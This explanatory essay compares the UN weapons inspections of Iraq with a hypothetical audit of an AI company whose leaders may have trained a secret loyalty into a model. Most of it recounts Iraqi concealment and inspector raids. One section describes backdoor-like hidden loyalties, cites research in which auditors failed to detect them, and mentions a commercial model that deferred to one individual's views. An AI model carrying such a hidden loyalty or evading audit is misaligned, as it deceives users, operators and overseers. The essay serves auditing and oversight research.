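# Lessons from the UN inspections of Iraq for auditing organizations that conceal

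## What were the UN inspections of Iraq, and why compare them with auditing an AI company?

United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998, and again from November 2002 to March 2003. Giving up these weapons was a condition of the ceasefire after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's leaders agreed, then ordered officials to hide much of what the country had. The inspectors had to work out the truth about an organisation that employed almost every witness and held almost all the records.

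Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the hidden weapons in 1991. Outsiders established this only after the United States and its allies invaded in 2003.

An outside auditor of an artificial intelligence company may one day face leaders who conceal evidence, as Iraq's did. If the company's executives are the suspects, they also employ the witnesses and control the servers that hold the evidence. The UN inspections of Iraq are a useful comparison because they are a rare case in which outsiders with legal powers spent years examining an organisation whose leaders were deceiving them, and much of the record is public.

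### What the Security Council ordered

The UN Security Council set the terms in Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, and Iraq had no say in them. According to a 2021 overview in The Conversation, the resolution was a condition for ending hostilities, and international sanctions would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

Iraq had 15 days to submit a declaration, its own account of its weapons programmes. Inspectors would then check the declaration on site and oversee the destruction of everything banned. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history compiled by the last of the inspection bodies, the ban covered finished weapons, stocks of chemical and biological agents, components, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and produce them. The Council also banned ballistic missiles with a range of more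 than 150 kilometres.

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It assigned the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA set up a group called the Action Team for Iraq. UNSCOM supported the Action Team and chose the undeclared sites that both would visit.

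The IAEA had already inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the war, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had missed a nuclear weapons programme. Those routine inspections depended heavily on what the host country chose to declare.

UNSCOM had little to copy, because the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system and diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. In its first months, its headquarters had about a dozen officers and experts, led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. Governments lent most of the specialists and kept paying their salaries. This arrangement got inspectors into Iraq within weeks, but it later contributed to the accusation that UNSCOM served the states that staffed it.

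Iraq and the UN settled the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters finalised on 18 May 1991. Inspectors could enter any place in Iraq, declared or not, without warning. They could examine and copy records, interview people, take photographs from the ground or the air, and send samples abroad for analysis. They could also bring their own equipment and use their own radio and satellite links, so they did not have to rely on telephones that Iraq might be tapping.

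These access rights could hardly be stronger on paper. But the mandate also called for respecting Iraq's rights and sovereignty, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the closing chapter of the same history, says that phrase created at least the impression of limits. Iraq used it to contest visits to presidential sites, security offices and other places it called sensitive.

### The inspections in outline

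- April to June 1991: the Council adopts Resolution 687. The IAEA makes its first inspection in May and UNSCOM in June.
- March 1992: Iraq admits that it failed to declare 92 banned missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions, and says that it has already destroyed them.
- Late 1993: Iraq accepts long-term monitoring of factories and laboratories that could serve a weapons programme. Resident inspectors start work at a new centre in Baghdad the next year.
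- August 1995: Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industry and was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, leaves for Jordan. On 20 August Iraqi officials take inspectors to a chicken farm and hand over boxes of weapons records, the Haidar Farm documents. Iraq admits in an official letter that it has been hiding weapons and papers.
- March 1997: a special UNSCOM team inspects 17 sites, most of them belonging to elite troops and the security services, in search of the people and methods behind the hiding.
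- October to December 1998: Iraq ends all cooperation on 31 October. UNSCOM stops inspecting on 16 December and withdraws its staff.
- 1999: the Council replaces UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, goes on to lead.
- November 2002 to March 2003: UNMOVIC and the IAEA inspect Iraq until the eve of the invasion. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a team that the invading powers set up, searches the country and finds no stockpiles.

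Iraq's admission in March 1992 that it had destroyed weapons in secret shaped most of what followed. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under the inspectors' supervision, and the inspectors called the secret destruction "unilateral destruction". Iraq had also got rid of many of the documents that described the weapons. UNSCOM was trying to draw up a material balance, a ledger that compares what a country bought or made with what it used, destroyed or still holds. Anything the ledger can't account for is missing, and possibly hidden. Without the intact weapons or the lost documents, nobody could complete the ledger, and UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq's conduct had made a full accounting impossible.

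It also changed the inspectors' job. The Council had assumed that Iraq would make declarations and the UN would check them. Once the declarations proved false, checking them taught the inspectors little, so they turned to investigation through document searches, interviews and computer forensics. South Africa and Libya, by contrast, admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in, and the inspections passed without incident. An auditor can learn from those cases if the host cooperates, but Iraq is the better guide to dealing with a host that lies.

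### Surprise visits and visits on suspicion

A no-notice inspection is a visit whose target the inspectors do not reveal until they arrive. UNSCOM inspected most sites this way and gave warning only where it needed Iraqi help, for instance to install cameras or to bring in crews and machinery for destroying weapons. A challenge inspection is a visit, prompted by suspicion, to a place that the inspected party has not declared. A challenge inspection can also be no-notice, because the term "challenge" describes why the inspectors come, not how much warning the host gets.

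UNSCOM could inspect undeclared sites of its choosing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which was still under negotiation in 1991, has a more cautious version of this power. Under Article IX, any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect another member at short notice. According to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026), the request must contain information that supports the suspicion, the OPCW's director-general prepares the inspection if the request meets the rules, and the accused state cannot simply refuse.

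Governments rehearsed challenge inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, but as far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a real one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) makes the legal case for using the procedure against Syria.

The allegations that Sudan's army dropped chlorine bombs in 2024 have not changed that so far. Sudan appointed a national committee, which reported finding no evidence. The United States answered that a domestic inquiry cannot replace independent verification and called on Sudan to give the OPCW full access (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). When the OPCW's director-general addressed the member states' annual conference on 23 November 2026 (Sputnik, 2026, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*), those states had still only asked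 Sudan for clarification, the mildest step under Article IX. A week later, the OPCW was still examining the allegations (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*).

So governments can hesitate for decades to use a treaty right to inspect on suspicion, and the evidence on how such inspections go when the host is unwilling comes mainly from Iraq.

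### The company under suspicion

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets their values by training the model, first on enormous amounts of text and other data, and then in a stage called post-training. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses, whose instructions it follows, and how it handles political questions. Nobody can tell how a model is disposed to behave just by reading its weights.

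This leaves room for a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary, along with hostile states and other powerful actors. The paper defines a loyalty as secret if nobody discloses it to the model's operators, users or auditors. Customers and regulators who do not know that a model favours the chief executive cannot respond, as they could if the company announced it.

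The evidence that this could happen is partial. Researchers have trained loyalties into openly available models as a demonstration, and auditors who could only question the models and read their answers did not detect them. The same paper mentions a widely used commercial model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering certain politically sensitive questions. That is a preference for one person in a working product, but it does not prove that anyone planted it deliberately. No one has yet publicly caught an AI company's leadership installing a secret loyalty.

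The reason to suspect a company's leaders, rather than a spy or a disgruntled engineer, is mainly their access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders and state actors as the top concerns, since senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly. They can also use versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The essay warns that once businesses and governments rely on a secretly loyal model throughout their work, it could help a small group concentrate power or even stage a coup. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* concludes that companies should control access to the training process without presuming that anyone, executives included, is trustworthy because of their rank.

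Suppose a regulator, a court or a worried board sends in auditors, meaning outsiders who check whether the company's account of its models and conduct is true. In an ordinary audit, the company supplies the documents, chooses the staff who will explain them and grants access to its systems. Here, the suspects control all three. The auditors would want rights much like those in the letters of May 1991: entry to any server, copies of any log, private talks with any employee, and a copy of the model weights to take away and test. In most cases, they would have to negotiate each right by contract or get it from a regulator or a court.

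### How a company differs from Iraq

UNMOVIC's inspectors warned that many of their lessons might not apply elsewhere. They noted that their mandate came out of a war and that future inspectors were unlikely to get the same power to go anywhere at any time.

The plainest difference is legal. The Council acted against a defeated state under sanctions, using Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures and authorise force. A company has property rights, trade secrets and good lawyers, and can ask a judge to narrow or stop an inquiry. But a company is also subject to a government with police and courts, whereas Saddam Hussein's officials answered to no judge when they destroyed their files. A court can issue a preservation order, which requires a company to keep its records unaltered from a given moment, and can punish people who break it.

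The evidence also differs. Chemical weapons and missiles need factories, depots and trucks, so UNSCOM could sometimes use aircraft and satellites to see Iraqi crews moving or destroying weapons parts. The traces of a secret loyalty would be mostly files: training examples, messages, the weights, and the logs of who ran which job and when. An administrator with the right permissions can alter or delete a file in minutes, with no activity visible from outside. Engineers can also measure a missile's range and compare it with the 150-kilometre limit, but there is no agreed way to measure loyalty.

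Iraqi witnesses had reason to fear the secret police. Officials known to the inspectors as minders accompanied them and sat in on interviews, and a scientist who said too much also put relatives at risk. A company can dismiss an employee, sue over a confidentiality agreement or withhold very valuable shares. These threats are far milder, and an employee can resign, hire a lawyer and talk to a regulator. But the threats may still be enough to silence an employee who has only a vague suspicion to report.

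Fewer people might also be in on the secret at an AI company, which may help the auditor. In Iraq, the country's leaders ordered the concealment and the security services helped carry it out. A secret loyalty might be the work of a few people who are deceiving their colleagues. The security team, the board and most of the engineers could then be on the auditor's side, if the auditor can work out which of them to trust.

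Finally, the inspectors knew that Iraq had once possessed forbidden weapons. UN missions had investigated chemical attacks during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. An auditor might start with only a rumour about a company that has done nothing wrong but cannot prove it. Iraq was in a similar position by the end, and UNMOVIC called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

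## How did Iraq hide its weapons programmes from inspectors?

In the spring of 1991 Iraq began an organised effort to hide its weapons programmes. A senior government committee gave the orders, the security services looked after the hidden goods and papers, and factory staff learned cover stories. UNSCOM pieced most of this together only after 1995, from Iraqi documents, aerial photographs and interviews, and parts of its account remain uncertain.

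### The decision to declare only part

After the Gulf War, the Iraqi presidency collected reports on the weapons its armed forces still had. A high-level committee that included Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, then decided to hand over only some of them. UNSCOM deduced the details of this policy from later evidence, and its report appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Iraq would give up mainly its least modern weapons and keep production equipment and the technical documents it needed to start again. It would also hide the full extent of its work on the nerve agent VX and on home-built long-range missiles, and deny having an offensive biological weapons programme.

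Iraq's declarations of April 1991 followed this plan. They left out about two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (1998), a briefing by the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM at the time of the briefing.

Iraq prepared its nuclear declaration in the same way. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion, Hussein Kamel told Jafar Dhia Jafar, the senior nuclear scientist preparing the declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Aziz feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraq's leaders also expected the inspections to end quickly, so a false declaration may not have seemed very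 risky.

A document from Al Atheer, a plant for designing and making a nuclear weapon, shows that a high-level committee instructed the plant to remove evidence of its real work, send its documents to hiding places, alter its buildings and prepare cover stories. The staff also held mock inspections to practise for the UN's visit.

UNSCOM's accounts of this document differ. The text of Butler's briefing in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) dates it to 4 April 1991, the day after the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. The United Nations report of January 1999 describes it as a report of the Al Atheer plant's achievements up to 7 June 1991, including how the plant carried out instructions from April. If the 1999 description is right, the plant's managers listed deceiving the inspectors among their achievements for the year. The inspectors did not see the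 document until August 1995, when they received the Haidar Farm documents.

### Who kept the secrets

On 28 June 1991 IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq was trying to move out of their reach. Iraq admitted in 1996 that two days after this incident it had formed a High Level Committee under Aziz to decide what to do about the weapons and materials it had kept. The committee chose to declare the nuclear programme, which Iraq did on 7 July. UNSCOM understood that the same committee ordered the unilateral destruction of other weapons that month. The Al Atheer document already mentions a high-level committee in April, so either an earlier committee existed or Iraq gave too late a date for this one.

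Iraq also hid documents. It first said it had ordered all documents on the banned programmes destroyed. After the Haidar Farm documents came to light, its officials gave a different account, which UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). They said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to protect their "important documents", which the directors took to mean those on production technology. The directors had very little time to pack them. Men from the special security organisations then collected the boxes without written orders and left no receipts.

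Iraq apparently kept moving papers for longer than it admitted. In March 1998 inspectors found a document from a factory that had made missile launchers. It describes a meeting on 20 February 1993 at which the factory promised to move some papers to "alternative sites" and destroy others, while keeping those of its commercial section. Butler pointed out that, according to Iraq's official chronology, all such papers had left the factories by October 1991.

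UNSCOM came to believe that the Special Security Organization (SSO), a powerful agency close to the presidency, directed much of the hiding. The Special Republican Guard, an elite force, supplied vehicles and trusted men. The agency that ran the weapons factories contributed its knowledge of the equipment and how to store it, and the foreign intelligence service contributed its experience of buying abroad through front companies. By the end of 1998, UNSCOM's informants were describing a small committee under Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, that took the main decisions and controlled a unit that moved and guarded the hidden items.

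The evidence for this account is strongest for 1991, when aerial images showed Special Republican Guard vehicles moving nuclear equipment. The manager of the Haidar farm also told inspectors that SSO officers had seized the farm in August 1995, about ten days before the UN got in. The claims about later years relied more on informants, whose reports could be very detailed and still wrong. A 1998 forum report from the Washington Institute said UNSCOM had information that Iraq was hiding three nuclear weapons, complete except for their fissile cores. The information included the names of the SSO officers involved and the type of truck they used. No such weapons were found after the invasion.

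Iraq rejected the idea, which presidential adviser Amir Al-Saadi called a "concealment theory" in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998). He blamed Kamel and a few other individuals for the documents and materials that had come to light in 1995, and said that the searches of sensitive sites since then had found nothing.

The first part of this defence is hard to believe. In August 1995 Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden information from Aziz, but it later admitted that Aziz had chaired the committee that dealt with the undeclared weapons. Al-Saadi's point about the searches is more credible, because they produced evidence of obstruction and some revealing papers but no hidden stock of weapons.

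### The villa and the hundred trucks

The case that UNSCOM investigated most closely began in July 1991. Major Izzadin al-Majid, an officer in the Special Republican Guard, received orders to take in a shipment of machinery and critical parts from Project 1728, Iraq's effort to build its own engines for Soviet-designed Scud missiles. Iraq was supposedly destroying this equipment in secret, but someone had diverted part of it. The major hid the shipment at his villa in Abu Ghraib, a suburb west of Baghdad, until the Guard took it away in March 1992. Iraq declared none of this, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who had taken part.

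When UNSCOM investigated, Iraq said that Kamel had ordered the deception. In its version, ten semi-trailers had carried engine parts to Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit. Crews blew up and buried the contents of nine, and the tenth was hidden near Baghdad.

UNSCOM checked this story against aerial images. In the first week of July 1991 there were more than 100 vehicles at Al Alam, not ten. They stayed until as late as 18 July, and the images show no sign of destruction before 22 July, by which time the vehicles had left.

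The amount of material at the site did not match Iraq's declaration either. Iraq had declared the destruction of what UNSCOM estimated at 100 tonnes of material there, but inspectors could account for only 12 tonnes. In late 1997, Iraq said its crews had gone back in the spring of 1992, dug up parts and melted them down. UNSCOM looked for the ingots from this and four other melting operations, and could verify 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq then said some of the material had ended up in rivers and canals.

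Inspectors also searched government and security offices around Tikrit for records of the convoy and found none. They learned that convoys under SSO control could pass through checkpoints without papers, which may explain the lack of records. Iraq denied that the SSO was involved and never explained the other 90 or so vehicles. In July 1998 its officials admitted that they had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of the engine parts.

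The images prove Iraq's account was false but do not show what was in the trucks. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq might have diverted far more than it admitted. That was a reasonable suspicion at the time, though nobody found a hidden missile force after 2003.

### Razed sites and a disguised plant

Buildings were harder to hide than machine parts. At the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, Iraq had tested calutrons, which are huge electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), an article by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that Iraq flattened the test building and covered the site with earth before the first IAEA team arrived. At other nuclear sites, crews buried equipment or kept it moving around the country on trucks.

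The Iraqis tore down several buildings at Salman Pak, a biological research laboratory, two weeks before inspectors came in August 1991. The buildings had survived the wartime bombing undamaged. The Iraqis also crushed a steel chamber for testing germ aerosols and left it at a dump several kilometres away. The inspectors found piles of ash and melted ring binders, and the Iraqis told them that bombing had destroyed all the documents. This got rid of a lot of evidence, but the recent demolition was itself suspicious.

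Iraq had disguised its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, since before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials knew what American satellites could see because the United States had shared images with them during the war with Iran. The plant stood inside a large military zone, so it needed no security fence of its own, and its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Western analysts saw no fence or obvious power supply and assumed the plant was unimportant. According to a Federation of American Scientists guide to the Iraqi sites, a chemical unit at the plant also had triple filters to keep traces of its work out of the air.

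Iraq had also picked an enrichment method from the 1940s that few analysts would recognise. When inspectors reached Tarmiya, officials said it was for testing high-voltage transformers. They passed off the first calutrons as mass spectrometers, laboratory instruments that work on the same principle.

### Watching the inspectors

Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, meeting rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to UN radio traffic. They also got spies into UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. According to a *Der Spiegel* story retold by Tucker, when Kamel met Rolf Ekéus in Jordan in August 1995, he recognised the UN's interpreter as one of his own agents and refused to talk while the interpreter was present.

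Inspectors sometimes had to warn Iraq themselves. They needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences. Teams named a large block of airspace to obscure their destination, but officials who knew of one sensitive site inside it could guess where to start removing evidence.

Inspectors repeatedly arrived unannounced to find that someone had already cleared the site. UNSCOM was slow to respond, partly because the UN was used to sharing information openly. It eventually set up secure rooms, had inspectors use call signs instead of names on the radio, and restricted who could read its reports. These measures only partly worked. The United Nations report of January 1999 said that Iraq still seemed able to predict when and where some inspections would take place.

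Writing in 1996, Tucker gave Iraq's spying as one reason raids after 1992 so often found nothing. It was not yet clear then how many of the weapons were already gone.

### "Cheat and retreat"

When inspectors proved that a declaration was false, Iraq typically made another partial admission and called it complete. Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and adjusted their declarations to fit. Over time the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, so they mostly contained what the inspectors already knew.

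According to the United Nations report of October 1995, Iraq mostly limited its admissions in missile talks that summer to cases where UNSCOM had evidence. The report also says that Iraq denied outright that it had ever made biological warheads, then admitted in August, after Kamel's defection, that it had filled 25 of them. Iraq acknowledged the true scale of its VX programme only when experts confronted it with its own documents.

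The inspectors had been making concealment easier by laying out their evidence whenever they demanded an explanation, which showed Iraq how little it needed to admit. They stopped revealing everything they knew, so Iraqi officials had to guess which lies the inspectors could disprove. In long interviews, UNSCOM's questioners went over inconsistencies in earlier statements, and even carefully coached officials sometimes revealed information by mistake.

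Iraq had reasons to admit things only gradually. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, its leaders feared that any new admission would provoke their enemies and embarrass the governments that defended them at the UN. Saddam Hussein complained to advisers in August 1991 that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how new revelations made an end to sanctions unlikely, while continued denial also kept them in place. The Iraq Survey Group was less sympathetic, concluding that the regime wanted to win sanctions relief by appearing to cooperate while preserving its ability to rebuild its weapons programmes. Both explanations may be true, especially of the early years.

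Iraq lost credibility by admitting to its programmes piecemeal. In her 2014 history of the nuclear inspections, excerpted in Milan's *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), Gudrun Harrer argues that years of such admissions ruined Iraq's attempt to come clean between 1996 and 1998. Jafar recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another", and that the policy repeatedly backfired on the officials who carried it out.

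### Where the system was weak

Iraq's concealment system worked well enough to protect its biggest secrets for more than four years, but it had weaknesses that inspectors learned to exploit.

One weakness of Iraq's concealment was that many people had to know about it. Site directors packed boxes, drivers moved them and guards watched over them, and any of these people might talk, as Major Izzadin did. Kathleen Bailey, who interviewed the first inspectors for a book, found that Iraq let only selected people deal with them. But inspectors could sometimes tell that people were missing. Iraq declared that ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. UNSCOM noticed that there was hardly anyone between the top officials and the technicians, and suspected that Iraq was leaving out its middle managers. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken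 part.

Concealment by such a large organisation was also hard to stop. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. Some officials held back information even after their superiors had authorised them to release it, because they feared Saddam's reaction.

The records were another weakness in Iraq's concealment. UNSCOM never believed that Iraq had burned them all, because they represented billions of dollars of research and engineering. The order to protect "important documents" showed that UNSCOM was right. The papers most useful for rebuilding a weapons programme were also among the most incriminating, and to keep them Iraq had to store them, move them and trust more people.

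Cover stories also had to agree with one another and with the physical evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed some missile launchers in July 1991, and for six years it coached witnesses to support this. Then UNSCOM produced aerial images showing no destruction at the site at that time, and Iraq changed the date to October. In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of warheads made for chemical or biological agents in a pit where Iraq had not reported destroying any. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted it had destroyed warheads there.

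Technical details could also expose a false cover story. Iraq said the Al Hakam factory made a bacterial pesticide for crops. But the factory's spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on plants and about the right size to lodge deep in human lungs. Iraq later admitted making anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there.

### Would a few executives have the same weaknesses?

Applying the Iraq case to a secret loyalty at an AI company requires inference. A few executives hiding such a loyalty would have fewer people to keep quiet than Iraq did.

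But the members of a small conspiracy also have many colleagues who know nothing about it. Iraq could coach its witnesses because most of them already knew there was something to hide. Executives could not easily coach an innocent engineer without making the engineer suspicious. If auditors asked what a particular training run was for, the engineer would probably answer honestly, and the answer might not match what the executives had said. So a small group would still have to keep its story consistent, and might find that harder than Iraq did.

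Iraq kept its production documents because it hoped to use them again. Executives who had already trained a loyalty into a model would probably have less reason to keep notes on how they did it. They would, however, need to keep the model in use for the loyalty to have any effect. Auditors could therefore ask for a copy of the model, which would be the most important piece of evidence, though they might still fail to find the loyalty in it.

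Even a small organisation could "cheat and retreat". A company's lawyers could answer each question as narrowly as possible and admit only what the auditors could already show. Auditors would have the same reason as UNSCOM to withhold some of their evidence. They would also have to be careful about inferring guilt from the answers, since many innocent companies tell outsiders as little as they can.

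## What did surprise inspections and document seizures find, and why did they find less over time?

Because Iraq's declarations were false, the inspectors relied mainly on no-notice inspections. In 1991, two such raids three months apart exposed Iraq's programme for enriching uranium and then its work on a nuclear bomb. After 1992 the raids mostly found nothing. The inspectors blamed Iraqi spying and obstruction, and they were partly right, but by then there was also much less to find.

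### How a no-notice inspection worked

To plan a raid, inspectors needed a reason to pick one building out of the many thousands in Iraq. At first the tips came from foreign governments, which drew on satellite images and conversations with defectors. From September 1991 UNSCOM could also request photographs from an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. The satellite images were so secret that UNSCOM's staff could not keep them, but they could keep the U-2 film and compare pictures taken months apart. By 1996, according to Tucker, a unit at UNSCOM's New York headquarters was choosing most of the targets itself, using the photographs, earlier inspection reports and data from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq.

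UNSCOM's chairman had already signed the paper designating the site. The chief inspector carried it and made it official by adding a second signature. Before flying to Baghdad, the team met in Bahrain for a briefing. It also studied a detailed map of the site drawn from aerial photographs.

The team then set out by road or helicopter with Iraqi minders, taking a roundabout route so that the minders would learn the target as late as possible. Satellite navigation receivers, still rare in 1991, helped a great deal. On one trip that June, the escorts drove a team to the wrong place and insisted it was the right one until an inspector took out a receiver and showed them where they were.

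When the inspectors arrived, they told the staff not to leave, and helicopters hovered over the perimeter to watch for anyone removing equipment. The inspectors could not physically stop people. Robert Gallucci, an American diplomat and UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, explained in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998) that "sealing" a building meant filming everything that went in or out. The team then walked through the site, questioned the staff and, at some chemical or biological plants, took samples.

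What the inspectors found depended heavily on small details. In the summer of 1991, an American intelligence analyst gave Gallucci the coordinates of a building at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, based only on a hunch. The minder said it was an abandoned army garage. It was empty, but a bomb-disposal expert on the team noticed an overhead crane with "Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission" written on it in English. Iraq had used the building to test its uranium-enrichment machines.

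### The magnets, June 1991

In May 1991, the IAEA's first team located the nuclear fuel Iraq had declared and found no proof of a secret programme. David Kay, an American IAEA official who led several later missions, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that senior people at the agency then wanted to announce that Iraq had fully complied. But as the team was leaving, American satellites photographed Iraqi crews digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. With help from a human source, analysts recognised the discs as magnets from calutrons, the machines Iraq was using to enrich uranium.

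A second team went to find the magnets. The IAEA normally gave the host at least 24 hours' notice of each visit, and 48 if possible. The team asked to enter a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where it knew the equipment had been taken, but the guards refused. Iraq opened the camp three days later, after protests at the highest level, and by then the magnets were gone (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*).

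The IAEA called about half of the team home, leaving Kay with five or six people. He decided to stop giving notice. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he said he told the Iraqis that the team would go "toward" the base it had tried before. American intelligence had meanwhile traced the magnets to a military transport base in Fallujah, further along the same road. On 28 June Kay's driver followed the Iraqi escort past the Fallujah base's gate, made a U-turn across the central strip and reached the guards before the escort could turn round.

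The base commander refused to let the inspectors in. But he apparently did not know what the security services had parked there, because he let some of the inspectors climb a water tower just inside the fence. About 90 seconds into their video, clouds of dust rose at the far end of the base as trucks left by a rear exit that the American photo analysts had said did not exist.

Some of the inspectors drove round to intercept the convoy. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed nearly a hundred vehicles and hid the film before the soldiers could take it. According to Thorne, the crews had left in such a rush that some of the magnets were uncovered and several trucks had stalled. Tucker concludes from cases like this that violators given short notice clear up in a hurry and leave evidence behind.

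Some IAEA inspectors told Kay he had put them in danger, because other countries might now expect them to turn up unannounced too. Kay thought he would have lost his job if the raid had failed.

Iraq could hardly deny what the photographs showed. On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further action, Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Much of the equipment was buried in the desert, where crews had tried to blow up some of the magnets but the metal was too thick.

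The raid was the inspectors' first great success, but it may also have made later raids less productive. Within weeks, Iraq began unilaterally destroying much of what the inspectors spent the next seven years looking for, and the raid may have prompted that destruction.

### The bomb papers, September 1991

Iraq now admitted enriching uranium but still denied that it had tried to build a bomb. In July 1991 a defector reported that Iraq was gathering its nuclear documents in one place, and gave some idea of where. The suspect building was close to the inspectors' hotel in central Baghdad. Kay, who jogged every morning, ran past it to see how well it was guarded.

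The inspectors planned this raid much more carefully than the one in June. Gallucci told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that the team rehearsed in another country. In Baghdad, the inspectors asked the minders to be at the hotel at 5.30 a.m. and would not say where they were going. Colleagues were already watching the building.

Even so, Iraq had expected an inspection. About two weeks earlier, it had warned the building's head of security in writing that Kay would lead one, and ordered him to remove all sensitive documents. The team found this order among the papers it seized. The head of security had written at the bottom that he could not do it in the time available. The raid would probably have failed if Iraq had started clearing the building a little earlier.

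On Monday 23 September the inspectors found documents about nuclear weapons, but Iraqi soldiers took them back and held the team for more than 12 hours, as Stars and Stripes (1991) reported the next day. The inspectors then collected a second set and refused to hand it over. They stayed in the car park because Iraq would not let them leave with the papers.

The standoff lasted four days. The team had brought its own vehicles, food and water, and used its satellite telephone to give live interviews to television and radio stations around the world. Kay thought Iraq left the telephone alone because it feared a military response if the team suddenly went silent. According to *UNSCOM*, an official United Nations chronology, Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement action.

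The team also used the telephone to report its findings directly to the US State Department, and the UN later apologised for this, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

The most important document was a progress report on the weapon itself. Iraq was working on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until a chain reaction starts. The report covered calculations of how the core would behave, early work on the firing system, and the initiator, a small device of polonium and beryllium that supplies the first neutrons. Other papers included organisation charts and payrolls, which showed how large and well funded the programme was.

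On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on nuclear weapons. A week later it admitted that it had built the Al Atheer plant partly for this purpose. Later teams were also able to ask better questions because of the papers. According to an IAEA inspection report from late 1991, circulated by the United Nations, Iraqi answers were vague, especially on points taken from the secret progress reports. The same team inspected parts of Al Atheer in depth for the first time and found more evidence of weapons work.

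### Held at the door

The inspectors already had the documents when the September 1991 standoff began, but in later standoffs they were still outside the building, so every hour of delay gave the people inside more time to hide evidence.

On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, after a tip that it held papers on ballistic missiles. Iraq refused for 17 days and gave way only when the Security Council threatened military action. Even then, the Los Angeles Times reported that Iraq's demand to keep Americans off inspection teams seemed to have succeeded for the first time. Tucker describes the search that followed as a full one, but Iraq had had plenty of time to remove some files.

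The next major standoffs came in March 1996, when Iraq held up one 43-member team five times in ten days. On 8 March the team tried to enter an Irrigation Ministry building to look for missile documents. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who came and went. After 18 hours Rolf Ekeus and Tariq Aziz agreed that part of the team could go in.

The searchers found an incinerator burning inside the building. When reporters asked about it, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, said that every building has some kind of smoke coming out, adding, "It is bad for the environment but that is life." UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, conceded that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating documents that had been there. Cameras at the doors could record people carrying boxes out, but could not show whether anyone was burning documents inside.

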